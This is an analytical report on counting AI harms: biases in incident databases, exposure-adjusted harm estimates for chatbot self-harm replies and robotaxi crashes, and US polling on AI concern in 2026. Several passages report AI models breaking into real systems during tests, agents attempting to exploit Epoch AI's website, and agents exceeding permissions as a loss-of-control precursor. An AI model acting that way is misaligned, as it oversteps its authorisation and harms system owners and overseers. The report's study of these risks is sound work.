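Counts of new entries in the AI Incident Database go by the date editors created each entry, not the date of the event. According to the database, much of the work between February and April went into searching Balkan news sources for incidents it had missed. From May to July, Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, worked backwards through Kosovo's local press, which supplied at least 15 of the 148 new entries. One of the 148 concerns a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

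Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The latest year has had less time for additions than the year before, so growth looks slower than it will later. Extra searching makes growth look faster if most of what it finds is recent. The table therefore shows that the database is growing faster, but it is weak evidence that harm is growing faster too.

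The OECD monitor's total, which combines incidents and hazards, rose by about 2,500 between May and mid-September 2026. It then grew roughly three times as fast, from about 17,000 when the newest entry on the OECD page was from 16 September to 18,100 when the newest was from 4 October. The autumn's wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks may explain some of the faster growth, but so may greater press interest or older events that the software added late.

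The kinds of harm reported have also changed, which the yearly totals don't show. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that entries about malicious use of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while those about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more entries than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. These breakdowns come from a tool that uses a language model to classify each entry. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study to check such models against expert reviewers.

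Entries also count equally even though the incidents differ enormously in size. They include a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users, and a delivery robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter.

### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps an event must pass before it appears in a database. They discuss the resulting biases for the process as a whole. The table lists typical examples under the step where each bias probably matters most.

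| Step | Harms that tend to get through | Harms that tend to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: somebody notices the harm | Sudden and dramatic harm, such as a robotaxi crash | Slow or diffuse harm, such as a credit model that penalises certain postcodes |
| Attribution: somebody recognises AI as a cause | Shocking output from a well-known chatbot | Fraud in which the victim never learns what tools the criminal used |
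| Recording: a record exists and survives | Harm in regulated sectors | Harm in places with few institutions to document it |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | Harm to people who can afford to sue or attract attention | Failures that companies keep quiet, and terrorism cases that governments keep secret |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | English-language stories on topics in fashion | Stories that only local media cover |
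| Scope: the event fits the database's definition | A single event with a date and a victim | A gradual loss of privacy or trust |

These losses multiply. If half of the remaining events pass each step, 1.6 per cent reach the database. If 60 per cent pass each step, 4.7 per cent reach it, and the count triples although the amount of harm has not changed. Small improvements in awareness and reporting could therefore raise the count by more than it rose from 2024 to 2025.

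Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 AI incidents linked to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. The companies' filings had at least mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to public information. The filings reflect investors' concern with failures that cost the company money.

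Recording incidents depends on a handful of people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted half of them, and Atherton alone had submitted 23 per cent. The yearly total could therefore change noticeably if one volunteer took a new job or found a better way of searching. The most frequent sources were American and British outlets, led by *The Guardian*.

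According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, because reports usually name the platform that carried a scam rather than the tool that made it. A database can still count a deepfake scam if somebody recognises the video as fake. As deepfakes improve, fewer victims will recognise them, so the number of recorded incidents could fall while the fraud grows.

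### Reporting, exposure and harm per use

A recorded count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose AI use doubled between 2024 and 2025 while the AI Incident Database's total rose by 55 per cent. If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22 per cent, because 1.55 divided by 2 is 0.78. If greater press interest raised that share by a quarter, harm per use fell by 38 per cent. If press interest declined and the share dropped by a third, harm per use rose by about 17 per cent.

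The same rise in the count could therefore occur whether AI was becoming safer or more dangerous per use. Exposure is often easier to estimate than the share of incidents that get recorded, so researchers usually adjust for exposure and treat the recorded share as constant. The OECD instead divides by press coverage. It notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. But AI news also covers share prices, product launches and politics. If coverage of those subjects grew faster than coverage of incidents, the incident share would fall even if AI had not become safer.

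Harm per use is the right figure for a person deciding whether to use a chatbot, but a health ministry planning crisis services needs total harm. If use triples and harm per use halves, total harm rises by 50 per cent even though each conversation is safer.

### The Mengesha framework

Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for separating these quantities with public data. It starts with a precise question, because two analysts who ask whether "chatbot incidents" are rising may be counting different things. The question specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity that exposes it to harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. In their main example, the question is in how many conversations per calendar year a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

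The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 is a direct reading from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, with incident databases supplying a minimum. Tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. In tier 4 the analyst gives no estimate, which the method requires if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

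That last rule is strict by the standards of AI forecasting. It would have excluded the forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028, because the 75th percentile of those answers was 200 times the 25th.

The two trends together place each question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

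If the evidence cannot establish either trend, the question is unclassifiable.

#### Chatbots and self-harm

For the self-harm question, a language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides. It found 12 for 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold. Nearly all of the 2025 total comes from two entries, one covering OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other covering a review of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

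The number of matches in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Human raters sometimes disagreed about whether an entry fitted a question. Their agreement averaged 0.68 for entries about chatbots and 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed with the raters slightly more than they agreed with one another, but this result is based on very few comparisons.

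No authoritative source gives the number of harmful conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built a tier 2 estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated from traffic data that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this rate to all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
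3. OpenAI had also tested its models' replies in difficult conversations of this kind. From its charts, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. Multiplying month by month gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence.

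They also test how much errors in the estimates could change the result. They assume that each harm estimate is probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5, then draw random values from those ranges. By their formulas, harm per conversation falls in about 82 per cent of draws and rises in about 14 per cent. Because the direction is uncertain, they then move part of the weight to "unclassifiable", which gives final weights of 58.6 per cent mitigating, 31.6 per cent unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent escalating.

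The classification depends mostly on OpenAI's tests of its own products. Errors in the number of users or in the 0.15 per cent largely cancel out, because they affect harm and exposure alike, but an error in the share of bad replies does not cancel out. If other companies' chatbots handled a third of the conversations and did not improve at all, the overall share of bad replies in 2025 would be about 42 per cent instead of 33, which is still lower than in 2024. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore holds even under this fairly pessimistic assumption.

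The word "mitigating" can still sound too reassuring, because the estimate implies 1.6 million more bad replies in 2025 than in 2024. The estimate also doesn't measure deaths, since a bad reply may do no lasting damage and a desirable one may fail to prevent a suicide. Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, and the trend on apps popular with them, such as Character.AI, may have differed from the trend on ChatGPT.

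#### Where the method abstains

Mengesha and colleagues find three of their four other cases unclassifiable. One concerns cyberattacks on large financial firms. Verizon, a telecoms company that compiles breach data, recorded a fall from 117 to 50 breaches at such firms between the two years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects which organisations supplied data. Nobody can count the attacks that failed, so exposure is unknown as well.

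For similar reasons, there are no usable figures for deepfake investment scams or wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. Deliberate harm is especially hard to measure because attackers do not announce their attempts. This seriously limits incident counts as a measure of rising risk, since cyberattacks and other misuse are among the dangers that worry experts most.

### Incidents compared with usage

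In July 2026 a group of insurers and researchers tried to calculate an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. Their report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), divides an index of incidents by an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by just over 80 per cent. The report twice calls this a usage-to-incidents ratio, which would have risen, but its figures are for incidents divided by usage.

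The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, similar disclosures from Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines active users of ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double.

Trout and colleagues checked whether the result depended on any one source. When they removed each series in turn, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11 to 31 per cent of its 2023 level. The ratio still fell clearly in 44 of the 45 combinations that left out one or two series. In the exception, which measured incidents only by the companies' disclosures, the ratio rose sharply, partly because figures for 2023 were missing.

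These checks cannot detect a bias that affects all the series together, and Trout and colleagues list several biases in their data. The companies' figures include prevented harms, such as banned accounts, and rise when the companies spend more on detection. The number of lawsuits depends on the legal market. Media attention inflates the count in the AI Incident Database, but Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting as AI becomes routine outweighs this. Because they have only three yearly data points, they describe the result as a direction, not a statistically established trend.

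They argue that including prevented harms makes the measured decline conservative. That is true only if prevented harms make up a growing share of the total, because a constant share would cancel out when they set the index to 1 in 2023. Growing underreporting would have the opposite effect, making the real decline smaller than the measured one. To explain the entire decline, the share of incidents that reach the index would need to have fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That seems like a large drop for two years in which press interest in AI was rising, so some of the decline is probably real.

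The size of the decline is much less certain than its direction. Spending on model access grew 25-fold, but usage can grow without adding opportunities for harm. For example, a reasoning model may use ten times as much text to answer the same question. The lawsuits include copyright disputes over training data, which have little to do with model reliability. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller decline. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent. Better detection may have hidden part of any improvement.

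The same report argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022 a typical case was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, while in 2025 families sued over deaths. If incidents become five times rarer per use but five times worse, the expected damage per use stays the same and total damage grows with use. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in concluding that insurers can cover AI, though the report also describes rising severity as a reason for insurers to worry.

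### Records that depend less on the press

Official records avoid some of these problems, because companies or victims file them directly. The best example is the US road safety regulator's record of crashes involving automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 qualifying crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. They classify the trend as mitigating with a weight of 91 per cent.

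The mileage for 2025 is an extrapolation, partly from milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo announced. The crash rate would have stayed level only if the true mileage had been about 108 million, or 42 per cent below the estimate. The conclusion that the rate fell is firm because the law requires crash reports and because mileage is a natural measure of exposure. Chatbots have no equivalent reporting law or measure of exposure.

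The FBI's figures for cyber-enabled crime depend on victims filing complaints. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that complaints about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, while losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. They also cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complained to an official body or a consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.3 per cent in one year, that alone would explain the whole increase in complaints.

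AI's role is even less clear. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 of the investment fraud complaints, or 6 per cent, mentioned AI, but 85 per cent concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The true share involving AI could lie almost anywhere between those figures. Most victims cannot know how a scammer wrote a message or made a video, so the 6 per cent figure partly reflects what victims believe. It will probably rise next year even if criminals' methods do not change, because people will have heard more about AI scams.

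Breach reports to Japan's privacy regulator come from the organisations that suffered the breach. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), the regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold, too suddenly to result from gradual improvements in reporting. Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, but the count cannot show how many. A single attack on a shared supplier could also produce dozens of reports.

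Surveys of organisations can also cover incidents that never reach the press. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. The remaining share fell from 28 to 21 per cent, and if most of that group had more than five incidents, the average number of incidents per affected organisation may not have risen. Press-based counts grew by 55 per cent over the same period, so at least part of that growth may come from changes in press coverage or from harms outside organisations, such as scams against individuals.

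### Whether a count can give early warning

An incident count lags the harm it records, often by a long time. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of the time between each event and its first report. A count of one kind of event could still give early warning of a more serious kind if the two are related. At the Longford gas plant, however, minor injuries and explosions were unrelated.

Most entries in the AI Incident Database have little connection with a large-scale catastrophe. Of the 148 added from May to July 2026, Atherton grouped 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 19 under errors in legal and other formal records. Eleven concerned AI agents or cybersecurity. Agents that exceed their permissions, unlike fake celebrity endorsements, are a plausible precursor of a loss of control, so an analyst who wants early warning should track the agent and cybersecurity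 incidents rather than the total.

Small counts make a rise hard to detect. Even if such events occur at random at a steady rate, a quarter with 11 could easily be followed by one with 18. The count would have to reach about 23 before the rise was statistically significant by the usual standard, and by then AI agents might already have changed considerably.

Near misses are more numerous than harmful incidents and occur earlier, because they include events in which luck or a safeguard prevented harm. Both databases include some. In autumn 2026, AI agents in a third-party safety test tried to exploit Epoch AI's website, and the AI Incident Database recorded the attempt as entry 1828. This attempt and the break-ins by AI models during tests earlier that year could be early signs of more serious incidents.

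The OECD's hazards are a poorer substitute. In October 2026 they included a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned that superintelligent AI could become dangerous, a former OpenAI engineer's criticism of safety measures, and Apple's plan to warn Mac users about AI agents. Counting such warnings makes the hazard series partly a measure of perception, so recorded hazards will rise when public figures become more alarmed, even if nothing else has happened.

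The public may never see the most useful reports. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report certain serious events to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the reports to be published and that both cover only a narrow range of events. Trout and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation, where pilots can report mistakes that caused no accident.

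Such a database would also need to record how many hours of testing and use produced the reports. A company that tests its agents for twice as many hours should expect to find about twice as many near misses, even if the agents are no more dangerous. Without the hours, companies that test more would appear to have more dangerous AI.

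## Public concern in the United States, 2021 to 2026

Recorded AI incidents more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but Americans did not become more worried about AI. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked U.S. adults every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the answers, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), alongside yearly totals from the AI Incident Database.

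| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Incidents that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | about 149 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 233 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 362 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | – |

Such series are rare because most surveys of opinion about AI cover only one moment, as Our World in Data points out. Nobody can separate what respondents think from the effect of the wording in a single survey, but that effect largely cancels out when a pollster repeats the question exactly.

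Pew Research Center has worded its question the same way since December 2022. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", after explaining that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. After June 2024 it began interviewing some people by telephone, whereas earlier surveys were entirely online. The 14-point jump in concern came between these two changes, so neither can explain it.

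The later changes in concern are too small to interpret. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier surveys were about as precise, a difference of up to about 2.5 points between two results could plausibly be sampling error. The two-point fall between 2023 and 2025 is within that range, so concern stayed roughly level while the incident count rose 2.4-fold.

### Why concern stayed level

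ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the jump. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, and Pew ran that year's survey about two weeks later, before most people had tried it. By the following summer, concern was 14 points higher. ChatGPT could also explain why concern then stayed level, because people can be surprised by a new technology only once. People may also have begun to picture something different when they heard "AI", such as a chatbot instead of speech recognition.

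Public concern jumped in 2023, and the biggest increases in incidents came afterwards. This one jump is not enough to establish public opinion as a leading indicator, because the incident count rose every year and a jump in concern at any date would have been followed by an increase.

The question may also be too coarse to register growing worry. It records whether concern or excitement is stronger, and more than a third of respondents choose the middle option. Suppose people rated each feeling from 0 to 10. Someone who goes from 7 for concern and 3 for excitement to 10 and 3 gives Pew the same answer both times. Someone who goes from 2 and 1 to 8 and 9 moves from "more concerned" to "more excited", although their concern has quadrupled.

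The national total also hides changes that cancel out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Pew has also asked whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and the changes since 2024 suggest that work accounts for part of the difference between age groups:

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | AI will mean fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
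|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

The four age groups rank in the same order by growth in pessimism about jobs as by growth in general concern, a match that would happen by chance one time in 24. Gallup (2026) similarly found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years rose from 62 to 75 per cent in one year, while the share of all adults rose from 73 to 79. Among people aged 50 to 64, however, more expected job losses in 2026 than in 2024 but fewer were concerned, perhaps because many will retire before the losses come.

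Changes in the two parties' views also offset each other. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were level, and in June 2026 56 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 49 per cent of Republicans. Because the danger from AI did not fall for Republicans and rise for Democrats between 2023 and 2026, a good part of the measure must reflect something else, probably the parties' changing relations with the AI industry and with President Trump, who favours fast development.

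Few voters rank AI among their top issues, even if they think it will probably end humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Most of the voters who named AI therefore had some reason other than extinction.

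Opinion on concrete matters can still change quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 93 per cent of the first group took part again. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country moved from 42 to 39 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Annenberg also averaged the individual changes among repeat respondents, which gave a smaller margin of error and the same conclusion.

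The public may also have been right not to react to the incident count. Some of the count's growth came from better recording, and incidents per unit of AI use probably fell. Most entries were scams, deepfakes and other events that few people outside the places affected would have heard about.

### Break-ins, warnings and the polls that followed

Events in the second half of 2026 were large enough to test what moves public opinion. Four companies' models entered real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, and the company published its report on 26 August. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Meta confirmed one in August, according to CNN, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

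Company leaders then called for a slowdown. The call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the news on 12 September. By 16 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also asked for slower development (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea within days, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Democrats used his position against him in the midterm campaign (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026).

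Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, before these events, so it cannot show their effect. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked an identical question before and after them. In March, 55 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 53 per cent in late September. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 per cent both times. Opinion on this question apparently did not move, perhaps because a break-in at a technology company has little to do with most people's daily lives.

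The Economist and the polling firm YouGov appear to have asked three times, in the same way, whether AI is advancing too quickly, and their figures rose. The early June and July results come from YouGov (2026) and the October results from Hendrix.

| AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June | 25–27 July | 2–5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65% | 63% | 71% |
| Democrats | 71% | 68% | 82% |
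| Independents | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Republicans | 66% | 56% | 59% |
| No opinion (everyone) | 12% | 11% | 7% |

The eight-point rise from July to October is larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, since the combined margin is just under five points. But the July poll covered adult citizens and the October poll covered only registered voters, who may follow the news more closely and be more willing to give an opinion. Among people who had an opinion, the share choosing "too quickly" was 74 per cent in June, 71 in July and 76 in October. The size of the rise therefore depends on whether it is measured from June or July, and some or all of it may come from the change in who was polled.

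On 9–11 May, YouGov asked a similar question and found that 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. Those answers add up to 100, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know". Comparing this poll with October's could therefore be misleading. It would suggest that opinion did not change over the summer, while comparing July with October suggests a jump.

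Between July and October the share rose 14 points among Democrats but only three among Republicans, although both had heard about the same break-ins. That summer the consultancy Engagious tested arguments for AI safety policies on voters. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, which may help explain the difference. Trump's rejection of a slowdown would also have pushed the parties apart. The figures for a single party are less precise than the totals, though, and Republicans' share had fallen ten points between June and July, before Anthropic, Meta or Google had disclosed anything.

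The polls cannot separate the effect of the break-ins from the effect of the warnings. Amodei's call made the news three days after the last of Anthropic's four disclosures, and every poll in September and October came after both. Reporters covered the two together, and a warning about AI acting on its own was more believable because AI had just done so. A poll that repeated an earlier question in the first week of September could have measured opinion after most of the disclosures and before the calls. A pollster could also run an experiment in which respondents read about the break-ins, the warnings, both or neither, but this would measure reactions to one paragraph rather than to weeks of news.

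In YouGov polling, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The two polls were three years apart, so the break-ins may not have caused this shift. The change fits the other series, in which Democrats' concern grew and Republicans' did not.

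### Too fast, or should slow down

Polls taken in the same month with different questions can differ by more than any of the changes over time. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, along with the wording of their questions.

| Poll | Dates | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should stop (30%) or slow down (47%) developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 77% |
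| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should stop (12%) or slow down (43%) development | 55% |

The highest and lowest figures are 22 points apart, although Quinnipiac and CBS News ran their polls about a week apart and both asked what companies should do. Quinnipiac's question included a reason, that nobody had yet evaluated the systems' safety, and an end point, while the CBS News question included neither. The share who wanted companies to stop altogether was 30 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll and 12 per cent in the CBS News poll. Quinnipiac also polled by telephone and CBS News through YouGov, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

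A person can also think that AI is moving too fast but not want American companies to slow down, because Chinese companies might not. That may be why only 41 per cent of Republicans in the CBS News poll favoured slowing or stopping development, while 54 per cent of those polled by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, thought AI was developing too fast.

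Small changes in the answer options also affect the results. In January, 33 per cent of Fox News's respondents thought the pace was about right and 1 per cent did not know. A month later, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 19 per cent chose "about right" and 16 per cent chose "not sure", which was one of the options. The two answers total 34 per cent in the first poll and 35 per cent in the second. Many people without a view probably choose "about right" when "not sure" is not an option, so reporting only the "about right" figure would considerably overstate contentment.

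Question wording affects how negative Americans appear to be about AI, but not whether negative views outnumber positive ones. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found more negative than positive views in every one. The gap ran from 15 points in an Ipsos poll, where 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent good, to 43 points in Pew's. The comparison included only surveys that recruited people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent when it asked a random sample the same question. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel and weights the results to match the population. Its levels therefore deserve more caution than Pew's, though its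 trends are less affected if the bias stays the same.

### From 22 to 73 per cent on human extinction

Questions about the end of humanity produce an even wider range. Between 13 and 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for *Politico* how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called it almost certain, 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. In all, 63 per cent, or about two thirds, saw at least a moderate risk. These are the results of other polls on the same subject:

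| Answer | Dates (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die (YouGov) | 29 May–1 June | 22% |
| Think AI will probably make humanity extinct (The Argument, voters only) | 29 May–3 June | 27% |
| See a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos) | 9–13 October | 33% |
| See at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (*Politico*) | 13–15 September | 63% |
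| Are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 24–27 September | 73% |

The polls differ mainly in how much a person had to believe to be counted. Respondents had to think that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone to agree with the first statement, but needed only some concern about something that might happen to be counted in the last group. The first two polls came before the company disclosures and the other three after, but timing cannot explain a 40-point gap between polls taken within a month of each other.

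Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Ratings of concern reflect how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could honestly answer "very concerned".

The autumn polls also suggest that Americans do not worry mainly about jobs. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65 per cent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*,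 report that about as many gave the same importance to protecting workers. The break-ins may have raised the figure for hacking, but no earlier poll is available for comparison. Even after the break-ins, when Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

People's views of AI company leaders affect how they take those leaders' warnings. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in those leaders. Someone who distrusts them may worry more about AI after hearing the warnings, because the same people are building it, or may dismiss the warnings.

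### Gloomier than the experts, but less likely to expect a disaster

Two sets of results from the LEAP panel in spring 2026 seem to contradict each other. The American public was the most pessimistic group in the first set, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports as shares of respondents. In the second set, reported as median probabilities, the public gave the lowest probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

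| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |
| Median probability of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |

The superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI's overall effect and also the most likely to expect a disaster. These views are compatible because the overall effect depends on all of AI's benefits and harms, while a single event is enough for the disaster forecast to come true. Similarly, most people who think air travel has been good for the world would also bet on at least one crash that kills 50 people in the next 25 years.

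The public's worries about AI are also mostly not about disasters of this kind. Weaker relationships, worse decisions and lost jobs could affect millions of people without any single event that meets the definition. Among the public, 36.9 per cent expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions and 39 per cent expect it to make them worse, while 58.3 per cent of experts expect an improvement.

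LEAP's ratings of AI's impact by 2040 suggest that the public also expects AI to matter less than experts do. Someone who expects AI to be moderately important and slightly harmful has good reason to give a major disaster a low probability. An expert who thinks AI will transform the economy expects it to be used far more, which creates more opportunities both for benefit and for something to go badly wrong.

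Part of the gap may arise because people seldom work out how yearly risks add up. If the chance of such an event were the same every year until the end of 2050, the public's 35 per cent would mean about 1.7 per cent a year and the experts' 62 per cent about 3.9 per cent. Both yearly figures are small, so people may underestimate the total over a quarter of a century. Forecasters with practice in probabilities are more likely to do this calculation.

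LEAP's public sample also looks more optimistic than the random sample in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, where 18 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years. Annenberg's respondents could also answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 35 per cent did.

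## Democracy and corruption: the same dispute in other fields

Scholars of democracy and corruption relied on people's judgements for decades because they could rarely measure either directly. Researchers in both fields have since compared those judgements with hard indicators. Political scientists still disagree about why the two differ on democracy. An economist measured corruption closely enough to check how accurate people's judgements of it were.

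### Is the world becoming less democratic?

The most detailed expert ratings come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which is based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden and has more than 4,000 experts. V-Dem aims for at least five experts to answer each question about a country, such as whether an election was free and fair. Each expert picks from a short scale whose options are described in words, and V-Dem combines the answers into indices. In 2023 it reported that democracy for the average person had fallen back to its 1986 level. Freedom House, an American organisation whose analysts agree on scores in meetings, has also recorded a decline.

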